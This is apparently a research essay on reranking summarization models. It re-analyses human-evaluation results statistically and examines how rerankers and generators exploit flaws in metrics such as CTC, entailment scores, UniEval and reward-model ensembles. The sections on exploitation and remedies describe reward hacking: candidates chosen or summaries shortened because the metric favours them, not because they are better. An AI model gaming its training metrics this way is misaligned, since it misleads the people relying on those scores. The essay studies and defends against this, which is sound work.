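Pernes and colleagues conclude that reranking improved BART's summaries by all three criteria on CNN/DailyMail, but clearly improved only fluency on XSum. There are too few judgements to support the first conclusion. On relevance, the split of .30 to .18 represents 18 judgements to 11. By a sign test, which ignores ties, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur 26% of the time with a fair coin (p = 0.26). The 8 to 4 split on consistency has a p-value of 0.39.

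CLIFF's advantage over the reranker on XSum is more convincing. On consistency, the linguists preferred CLIFF's summary in 16 judgements and the reranker's in 6 (.27 to .10, p = 0.052). On relevance, the split was 17 to 5 (p = 0.017). But these p-values are calculated as if all the judgements were independent, and two linguists judged each document. Both preferred CLIFF's summary on consistency for only three documents, so the 16 judgements in its favour came from 13 documents. The 6 in the reranker's favour came from between three and six documents. Counting each document once gives a consistency split between 13 to 3 (p = 0.02) and 13 to 6 (p = 0.17).

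The reranker beat BART on XSum fluency by 18 judgements to 4, which gives the lowest p-value of its results, 0.004. Those judgements could come from as few as 11 documents, split 9 to 2, which would raise the p-value to 0.07. The reranker was not trained for fluency, and Pernes and colleagues suggest that it or its metrics may have an implicit bias towards fluent summaries.

The consistency judgements on CNN/DailyMail also look noisy. The reranker beat BART by 8 to 4, BART beat CLIFF by 11 to 10, and CLIFF beat the reranker by 12 to 7, so the judgements don't give a clear ranking of the three systems. The linguists agreed on 50% of these comparisons, while two people answering at random in the same overall proportions would have agreed on about 55%. They chose opposite summaries only 1% of the time, so most of their disagreements were about whether to call a tie. One of them may have declared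 more ties than the other. On relevance they agreed 63% of the time, well above the 37% expected by chance.

### The sample, the reranker or the metric

CLIFF's win on XSum contradicted the automatic scores, so Pernes and colleagues considered whether the sample was too small, the reranker had failed to follow its metrics on these documents, or the metrics were wrong.

They checked the second by computing the CTC scores of the summaries that the linguists had read. The reranker's summary scored higher than CLIFF's on consistency for 22 of the 30 documents and on relevance for 20. Across all 30, the reranker averaged 83.9 on consistency and 54.3 on relevance, compared with 80.2 and 49.9 for CLIFF. The scores therefore conflicted with the linguists' judgements of the same summaries, and a failure to follow the metrics cannot explain that conflict. The consistency gap was close to the one on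 the full XSum test set (86.0 and 82.6), so by that measure the 30 documents were not unusual.

The best evidence against the metric comes from the three documents on which both linguists found CLIFF's summary more consistent. In all three, the reranker's summary contained obviously made-up information and CLIFF's did not, yet CTC consistency scored the reranker's summary higher in two of them. These cases show that the metric can make serious errors, but not how often. They were chosen because people preferred CLIFF's summaries, and even a very accurate metric would get some cases selected this way wrong. Estimating the error rate would also require the documents on which people preferred the reranker's summaries.

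The comparison with BART is better evidence of what the reranker learned, because CLIFF is a different generator and may write better summaries than any of BART's eight candidates. On XSum, reranking raised BART's average CTC consistency from 83.2 to 86.0, but the linguists' judgements of consistency split 9 to 8. A reranker that had learned the metric's flaws could produce this result, but so could one that really improved consistency, because only 17 judgements were not ties. Even if those judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reranker's share runs from 28% to 77%.

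Pernes and colleagues attribute the conflict to flaws in the CTC scores and advise caution with highly abstractive summaries. The advice is sound, but the sample is too small to show that the metric's errors cancelled out the benefit of reranking.

### How many documents a firmer answer needs

Suppose that readers who see a difference prefer one system with probability $p$. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level, a study needs about

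$$n = \left(\frac{0.98 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

judgements that are not ties. Dividing $n$ by the share of judgements that are not ties gives the number of documents, with one reader for each. The first three rows below assume that the splits in the linguists' study were the true ones. The last assumes a modest advantage for the reranker over BART where the study found almost none.

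| Comparison | Assumed split without ties | Judgements that are not ties | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIFF and reranker, XSum consistency | 73 to 27 | 37% | about 100 |
| Reranker and BART, CNN/DailyMail relevance | 62 to 38 | 48% | about 270 |
| Reranker and BART, CNN/DailyMail consistency | 67 to 33 | 20% | about 340 |
| Reranker and BART, XSum consistency | 60 to 40 | 28% | about 680 |

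The figures in the first three rows are probably too low, because small studies tend to exaggerate the differences that look interesting enough to follow up. Comparing a reranker with its own generator realistically requires at least a few hundred documents. Thirty documents are enough to find examples of errors but not to measure a modest improvement.

### Gains that people confirmed and gains they did not

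In 2019, Falke and colleagues tried reranking summaries for factual accuracy, using models trained to judge entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). For each summary sentence, they took the highest entailment score from any sentence in the article, then averaged these scores over the summary. On 107 validation articles with at least one correct and one incorrect candidate, the generator's first choice was incorrect 42.1% of the time. Reranking with the entailment model ESIM reduced this to 39.3%. On 100 test articles, however, reranking with it increased the share of incorrect summaries from 26% to 29%.

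The reversal could be chance rather than a failure to generalise, because both changes are small. On the validation articles, ESIM replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one 23 times and did the opposite 20 times. On the test articles, it made 11 improvements and 14 mistakes. The test was also harder, because ESIM chose from 100 candidates instead of 5, and some articles may have had no correct candidate. BERT did better on the validation articles, with 25 improvements and 10 mistakes (p = 0.017), but the researchers did not have it in time for the test.

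Some of the models' errors would be obvious to a reader. An article said that a house built for a former Australian prime minister "has been opened for inspection just a day after his sudden passing". All five entailment models gave a score of at least 96% to a summary sentence saying that the house "was built for inspection" a day after his death. When Falke and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two summary sentences was correct, the workers got 16% of the pairs wrong, while ESIM, the best of the models, got 32% wrong.

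Roit and colleagues used a much larger entailment model, with 11 billion parameters, to train a generator on XSum. A second term in the reward kept the generator close to its starting point, and they tried a weak and a strong version of it. The table compares the share of summaries that the entailment model accepted with the share of ratings in which people said the article supported the summary:

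| System | Accepted by the entailment model | Accepted by people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.9% | 27.3% |
| CLIFF | 68.2% | 28.3% |
| Fine-tuning only on references the model accepted | 74.5% | 31.3% |
| Trained with the entailment reward, strong restraint | 83.2% | 39.0% |
| Trained with the entailment reward, weak restraint | 94.7% | 56.6% |

The entailment model was far too lenient, but it ranked the five systems in the same order as people did. The weakly restrained generator gained 31 points over ordinary fine-tuning when scored by the model and 29 when scored by people, so the gap between the two scores barely changed. If the generator had mainly exploited the metric, the gap would have widened during training. A large gap between a metric and human judgement therefore does not by itself show exploitation. People also rated the new summaries higher for covering the important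 points, although the summaries were shorter.

The gains are too large to be chance. Roit and colleagues give the 56.6% a margin of error of 5.6 points, but that margin assumes the three ratings of each summary are independent. Since all three raters agreed on 60% of summaries, a better estimate is about 7.6 points, which is still far less than the improvement.

Most of the remaining errors were ones the entailment model had missed. A majority of raters rejected 39 of the best system's 100 summaries, and 28 of these added a detail such as a name, number or job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which was true but not in the article. Such details may have passed because the entailment model relied partly on its background knowledge. Training a generator or reranker on its scores would not penalize them.

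### Training on a language model's verdicts

In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as target metrics for training BART. Each GPT model ranked eight candidate summaries of a CNN/DailyMail article, and BART was trained to give higher probability to the better-ranked ones. As the judge, GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from both trained versions of BART to its own.

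Other judges disagreed about the version trained on GPT-4's rankings. GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's summaries, and so did crowd workers, by 61 to 39. One language model's preference was therefore poor evidence of quality. Yet BART had learned something useful from the rankings. Acting as expert raters, the researchers preferred this version to a BART that had only learned to imitate GPT-4's summaries, by 39 to 17 on 50 articles, counting ties for both sides.

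In another comparison, GPT-4 preferred a BART trained on Llama 2's summaries over GPT-3.5, while the experts slightly preferred GPT-3.5, by 28 to 25. The paper concludes that GPT-4 failed to detect small differences in quality, but two equally good systems might also score 28 to 25 on 50 articles. GPT-3.5 had a larger lead, 34 to 22, on covering the important points. Any mistake GPT-4 made here was an ordinary evaluation error rather than a result of exploitation, because GPT-4 had no part in training this BART.

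### Whether a language model can replace the readers

A language-model judge could compare thousands of summaries for the cost of a small study with human readers. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4's rankings agreed with the experts' majority vote slightly better than a single crowd worker's did (0.105 and 0.062, where 0 is chance), but worse than the majority vote of three crowd workers (0.166). All three scores are low, partly because the summaries were close in quality and the experts agreed with each other only 55% of the time. GPT-4 also favoured whichever summary came second, and it gave inconsistent verdicts on about half the pairs when the order changed. A tester should therefore show the judge every pair in both orders.

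Newer judges do better, though the evidence is still mixed. Gehrmann's 2025 comparison used SEAHORSE, a collection of human ratings of summaries in several languages. Language models agreed with the human label 70% to 74% of the time, about as often as human raters agreed with each other. But the fine-tuned model correlated better with the labels, so the judges missed something predictable, which may have been a real quality of the summaries or just a habit of the raters. However, Gehrmann also notes that language models outperformed dedicated metrics in a similar setting in another 2025 study.

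GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 89% of the time, which implies that they share most of their errors. If each was right 72% of the time, both were wrong in 22.5% of cases. So when one judge was wrong, the other was also wrong 80% of the time, compared with 28% if their errors were independent. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels, but a second judge would rarely reveal the rest.

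Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues provide the strongest recent evidence in favour of language-model judges. In their study, five language models wrote summaries and judged each other's, and the researchers excluded verdicts on a model's own summaries. The models judged the human-written summaries better than the model-written ones in 70% to 95% of comparisons, close to the crowd workers' 66% to 90%. For both groups, the human advantage was in informativeness and faithfulness. Including self-judgements reversed the result for some models and criteria.

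This agreement concerns averages over summaries that differed widely in quality. A judge that can tell human writers from language models may still fail to pick the better of a reranker's candidates, which may differ by a single fact.

Vasava and Jiang studied how two smaller judges produce a rating. They gave a judge a summary with an inserted error, replaced the judge's internal values at one point with those from the correct version, and measured how far the rating recovered. In the early layers, the replacement had most of its effect at the changed word. Information about the error moved to the end of the input in the middle layers, and the rating formed at the 25th or 26th of 32 layers. Where an error changed the rating, the judges were therefore responding to the error itself, not just to a general impression of the summary. The study did not compare the judges' ratings with people's.

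A tester doesn't have to choose between judges and readers. Suppose a judge compares 2,000 pairs of summaries and people compare 200 of them. The judge prefers the reranker's choice in 60% of all the pairs and in 62% of the 200, while people prefer it in 54% of the 200. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, which the tester can measure on the 200 pairs. If both vary equally, the best estimate of human preference over all 2,000 pairs is

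$$54\% + \rho\,(60\% - 62\%)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, about the best correlation that Gehrmann found for a language model, the formula gives 53%. The judge's bias in favour of the reranker cancels out because the formula uses only the difference between the judge's two figures. The variance of the estimate is multiplied by $1 - \rho^2(1 - 200/2000) = 0.775$, so the 200 human comparisons give as precise an estimate as about 258 would without the judge. A correlation of 0.8 would raise that number to about 470.

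## Reducing exploitation when the tests find it

A remedy helps only with the fault it addresses. For example, training a reranker on summaries from more generators will not stop it from copying a flaw in its metric.

| What the tests found | Remedy | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut tied to one generator | Train on candidates from several generators and on edited summaries | Flaws in the target metric, except those the edits cover |
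| A known gap in the metric | Add a metric that covers the gap | Flaws that both metrics share |
| Errors that differ between rerankers | Average several rerankers | Errors that all of them make |
| Quality that falls as candidates are added | Use fewer candidates, or penalise unusual ones | Flaws that affect ordinary candidates |
| A flaw in every available metric | Train on human preferences | The raters' biases and the new model's own errors |

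### More varied training candidates

A reranker will not learn that shorter summaries are better if this is true for only some of the training generators. The generator should change from document to document, but all the candidates for one document should come from the same generator. Otherwise the reranker can do well by recognising the stronger generator's style.

Ravaut and colleagues varied only the decoding method, but their results support this approach. When SummaReranker chose among PEGASUS's ordinary beam-search summaries, training on those alone gave a ROUGE-1 of 45.56, and adding diverse beam search to the training data gave 46.13. On diverse beam-search summaries, the mixed training made almost no difference (46.83, compared with 46.86). BART showed the same pattern. Part of the gain may have come from training on 30 candidates per document instead of 15.

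Training on edited summaries can also correct for some of the metric's errors. The developer changes one fact in an accurate summary and trains the reranker to place the altered copy below the original, regardless of their metric scores. The two have nearly the same length and wording, so neither feature predicts the right order. The reranker might learn to detect signs of editing, so in half of the pairs the better summary should be a reworded version of the original that keeps its facts.

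The best evidence for training on edited negatives comes from CLIFF, which learned from corrupted summaries and beat the energy-based reranker in human evaluations on XSum. But CLIFF is a generator, so the result may not carry over to rerankers. A model trained on edited negatives also learns only the kinds of errors they contain, as FactCC's trouble with common-sense errors shows.

### Adding metrics together

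SummaReranker can train on several metrics at once. A language model takes the document and one candidate summary as input, and a separate prediction head for each metric estimates the probability that the candidate scores best on that metric. The heads share a set of small subnetworks, but each head combines their outputs using its own weights. Training minimises the average of the heads' losses, and the system outputs the candidate with the highest sum of probabilities.

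Ravaut and colleagues used ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and BARTScore, which measures how probable the model BART finds one text given another. These are results for 30 PEGASUS candidates per CNN/DailyMail article:

| Metrics used in training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first choice of diverse beam search) | 44.56 | 20.90 | 87.36 | −2.81 |
| The three ROUGE scores | 47.16 | 22.55 | 87.74 | −2.71 |
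| BERTScore and BARTScore | 45.00 | 20.90 | 87.56 | −2.55 |
| All five | 46.59 | 22.41 | 87.77 | −2.58 |

Training on all five metrics was a good compromise. It kept 78% of the ROUGE-1 gain from training on ROUGE alone and 88% of the BARTScore gain from training on the two model-based metrics. However, the five metrics overlap. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.98 on PEGASUS's summaries, so ROUGE in effect had about three-fifths of the weight. Neither ROUGE nor BERTScore uses the source document, which limits how well the combination protects against invented facts. Three graduate students compared 50 pairs of summaries per dataset and, on average, judged SummaReranker's choice more faithful more often than PEGASUS's, but that sample is too small to be conclusive.

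Pernes and colleagues trained one of their rerankers on the sum of CTC consistency and relevance. Compared with training on relevance alone, this raised consistency on CNN/DailyMail from 95.93 to 96.15 and FactCC from 60.28 to 61.67, while relevance fell only from 63.40 to 63.32. But the two scores overlap. Write $c$ for consistency and $r$ for the share of the reference that the summary covers. Relevance is $c \times r$, so the target is

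$$c + cr = c\,(1 + r)$$

With typical values of $c = 0.95$ and $r = 0.65$, raising $c$ by one point adds 1.65 points to the target, and raising $r$ by one point adds 0.95. Any flaw that inflates consistency therefore inflates both terms of the target. The linguists found invented details in summaries that this reranker chose.

A plain sum also gives the most influence to the metric that varies most among the candidates. If coverage has a standard deviation of 10 points and accuracy has a standard deviation of 2, the sum will mostly follow coverage. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) divided each score by its standard deviation before adding them. They were training a small language model to summarise several documents at once, with a reward for covering the documents' topics.

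Their second reward was for keeping to a target length, because summaries in early trials ran up to five times the target. Two of the researchers later read 200 summaries and found none that just repeated topic words. They decided against an entailment metric because it gave high scores to summaries that closely followed a source's first paragraph.

### Setting a minimum for each metric

Even with equal scales, a high score on one metric can make up for a failure on another. Take the article about Harwick's swimming pool, and suppose that a classifier estimates the probability that a summary is consistent, while a second metric measures coverage but, like QuestEval's recall, gives credit for wrong answers. The scores are invented:

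| Candidate | Consistency | Coverage | Sum | Product | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harwick's swimming pool will shut in June because of its £2 million repair bill. | 0.90 | 0.68 | 1.58 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Harwick council voted on Tuesday to close the town's swimming pool in July because repairs would cost £2 million. | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The pool opened in 1962. | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

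Ranking by the sum selects the summary with the wrong month, because its lead in coverage outweighs its low consistency. Requiring at least 0.80 for consistency and 0.50 for coverage leaves only the first candidate. Ranking by the product or by the lower of the two scores also selects the first candidate, though its lead under the product is narrow.

A minimum score cannot help if the metric misses the error. The simplified CTC score that averages over words gave 0.95 to the summary with the wrong month and 0.86 to the accurate paraphrase, so any minimum that rejected the first would also reject the second. Minimums also require scores that are comparable across documents, and a reranker's energies are not. The developer should therefore apply minimums to the metric scores, set them using summaries that people have labelled, and decide what the system does when no candidate passes, such as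 drawing more candidates or sending the document to a person.

Researchers have tried the other two rules when training generators. *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning* (Ryu, Do and colleagues, 2024) trained BART using the lowest of its four UniEval scores as the reward. The scores rate coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. On CNN/DailyMail, relevance, the lowest of the four, rose from 0.702 to 0.734, and the average rose from 0.867 to 0.885. The QuestEval score, which was not used in training, fell from 0.594 to 0.555. It fell almost as far with a second method, which removes conflicts between the training signals for the four UniEval scores.

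The drop in QuestEval on the news articles could mean that the reranker exploited UniEval. But the new summaries were also shorter on average, and leaving things out would lower QuestEval's recall. BERTScore rose, and on a dataset of US legislation QuestEval rose slightly too. Readers would have to compare the summaries to determine the cause, but without QuestEval, nothing would have indicated a problem on the news articles.

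In *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (2025), Song, Liu and colleagues instead multiplied the scores, after subtracting the lowest score in each group of summaries and adding a small constant. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, this gave an average UniEval score of 0.943 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 0.922 for a weighted sum. Consistency rose from 0.903 to 0.926, but relevance fell from 0.954 to 0.934. Song and colleagues evaluated the summaries only with UniEval, which they had also used for training, so the result shows that multiplying balances UniEval's scores but not that readers would notice an improvement. They also had to add a length rule, because summaries shrank drastically when UniEval was the only reward.

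### Averaging several rerankers

Rerankers trained in the same way can still make different mistakes, and averaging their scores cancels some of them. Suppose that quality and each reranker's error have a standard deviation of 1 among a document's candidates, and that the errors of any two rerankers have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of $m$ rerankers has an error variance of

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}$$

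Using one reranker to choose from eight candidates improves quality by about 1.0. Using five rerankers would improve it by 1.30 if their errors were unrelated, and by 1.13 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. If all five made the same errors, the improvement would be no larger than with one.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Each ensemble or single reward model chose the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, and a larger reward model compared that choice with an ordinary summary from the same generator. With members of the largest size, the chosen summary won 90.0% of the time when pretraining differed, 87.3% when only fine-tuning differed, and 85.3% when a single model chose. The larger reward model had learned from the same preferences as the smaller ones,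 so it may have shared some of their errors. However, a separate language model used as a judge also rated the choices of the ensembles with different pretraining higher.

Starting each reranker from a different public model would be cheaper than pretraining five models from scratch and would probably provide at least as much variety.

A cautious developer might use the lowest score in the ensemble instead of the average. This helped slightly with the smallest models, but with the largest it won 88.3% of comparisons, against 90.0% for the average. The lowest score can also be misleading when models trained on comparisons score the same document's candidates at different levels. If one model gives two candidates 1 and 2 and another gives them 12 and 11, the lowest score always comes from the first model, and the second has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by training the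 scores in each pair to add up to roughly zero. With energy-based rerankers, the developer can subtract each model's average energy for the document.

Neither kind of ensemble removed the loopholes that all its members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles to train generators, rewards for factuality made summaries shorter and less likely to contain numbers, because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances of error. Rewards based on human preferences made summaries about twice as long and also roughly doubled the length of the longest passage they copied, although people had preferred longer summaries only slightly in the training data.

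Every member of the ensemble gave higher scores for these changes, so disagreement between members could not be used to detect the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that models trained on the same data may extrapolate in the same wrong direction when outputs become unusual. A reranker cannot shorten summaries itself, but it could still favour candidates without numbers. The feature tests described earlier would reveal this, so the developer should repeat them on the ensemble.

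### Selecting less aggressively

If quality peaks and then falls as the number of candidates grows, the simplest remedy is to limit the number to near the peak. Using fewer candidates may sacrifice little quality. SummaReranker's ROUGE-1 was 47.16 with 30 candidates and 47.04 with 60, and Ravaut and colleagues recommend six to eight as a good balance between speed and performance. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which best-of-n selection got worse beyond 16 candidates when 25% of the preference labels were wrong, which is roughly how often human raters disagree. The right limit depends on the reranker, so a developer should use human ratings to find it instead of adopting 16.

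The same paper describes two penalties for moving too far from the generator. One uses KL divergence. A system that always output the summary $y$ would be $-\log p(y \mid x)$ nats from the generator, so the rule is to choose the candidate with the highest value of

$$s(y) + \beta \log p(y \mid x)$$

where $s$ is the reranker's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages strange candidates, but it also favours short ones, because every token lowers the probability. If tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.05, a 60-token summary starts a full point behind a 20-token one. Nor does the penalty remove an invented fact that the generator considers likely.

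The other penalty uses the Wasserstein distance, which for a single summary is its average distance from the generator's other outputs. This penalty therefore favours summaries that are similar to those outputs, as minimum Bayes risk decoding does.

Soetedjo and colleagues tested a closely related combination on summaries in 2026. They compared each of 16 candidates with 64 other sampled summaries, using the entailment-based metric MENLI, and took the average as the candidate's consensus score. They then standardised this score and a factuality score, and gave consensus a weight of 0.75 and factuality 0.25. These are averages for sampled CNN/DailyMail summaries from BART, PEGASUS and T5:

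| Selection | ROUGE-1 | MENLI entailment | FIZZ | UniEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 39.96 | 4.46 | 39.36 | 81.37 |
| FENICE only | 40.52 | 5.96 | 55.83 | 85.18 |
| Consensus only | 40.36 | 11.29 | 47.26 | 81.41 |
| Consensus and FENICE | 40.60 | 10.44 | 52.44 | 83.34 |

The combination scored higher than no reranking in every column, but these results give little reason to prefer it to FENICE alone. Its clearest advantage is on MENLI, which was also used to compute the consensus. On UniEval, which was not used in the selection, FENICE alone scored higher. With candidates from diverse beam search, the combination was slightly ahead on UniEval (90.14 to 89.54), but on XSum with diverse beam search, every form of reranking lowered ROUGE.

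Crowd workers also rated summaries of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles. They gave the combination 4.87 out of 5 for factuality and BART's own summaries 4.79, a small difference for a sample of that size. The workers did not rate the summaries chosen by FENICE alone, so the study can't show whether consensus helped. Their agreement is also weaker than the reported 0.70 implies, because Soetedjo and colleagues used only the two most similar of the three rankings for each article. People who ranked five summaries at random would score about 0.35 by that method.

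The reranker can also draw its output at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely, instead of always taking the top one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* found that this helps with large numbers of candidates, when the highest score is most likely to be an overestimate. The degree of randomness needs tuning. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robotics study with 75 candidates, no single setting was best on both measures of safety for every type of scoring error, and the benefit was modest.

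### Training on human preferences

If all the available metrics share a flaw, the developer can train the reranker on people's choices between summaries, so that metric errors no longer limit what it can learn. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way remained useful on summaries from the best generators, where ROUGE did no better than chance.

A ready-made preference model may not be good enough. Li and colleagues also trained their small generator with a public reward model that predicts human preferences. On news articles, the resulting summaries scored 0.706 for similarity to the references, on a measure based on language-model embeddings, compared with 0.721 for the untrained model and 0.798 for training with their topic reward. Readers might have liked the summaries more than this measure suggests, but a developer should check such a model against people's judgements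 of the reranker's own candidates before relying on it. Collecting enough judgements to train a new one is expensive, since Gao and colleagues' reward models learned little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

A reranker trained on preferences can still exploit flaws in its target. Raters may reward fluency or length and overlook a wrong date, and training can magnify even a slight preference, as it did when length doubled in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment. Asking raters to check accuracy and coverage separately, on pairs of similar length, should reduce the problem. But the reranker will still make its own errors in predicting those ratings, so it needs the same tests as before.

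Once a developer adds a metric such as FactCC to the target, a higher score on that metric no longer shows that the summaries have improved. Developers should therefore keep at least one metric out of every round of training and tuning, as Ryu and colleagues did with QuestEval.

The same applies to human judgements. Suppose a developer tries five repairs that make no difference, and readers compare each with the original system on a separate set of 200 pairs, without ties. By chance alone, the best of the five will win about 54% of its comparisons on average. If readers then judge that repair on documents that were not used to choose it, its expected win rate is 50%.
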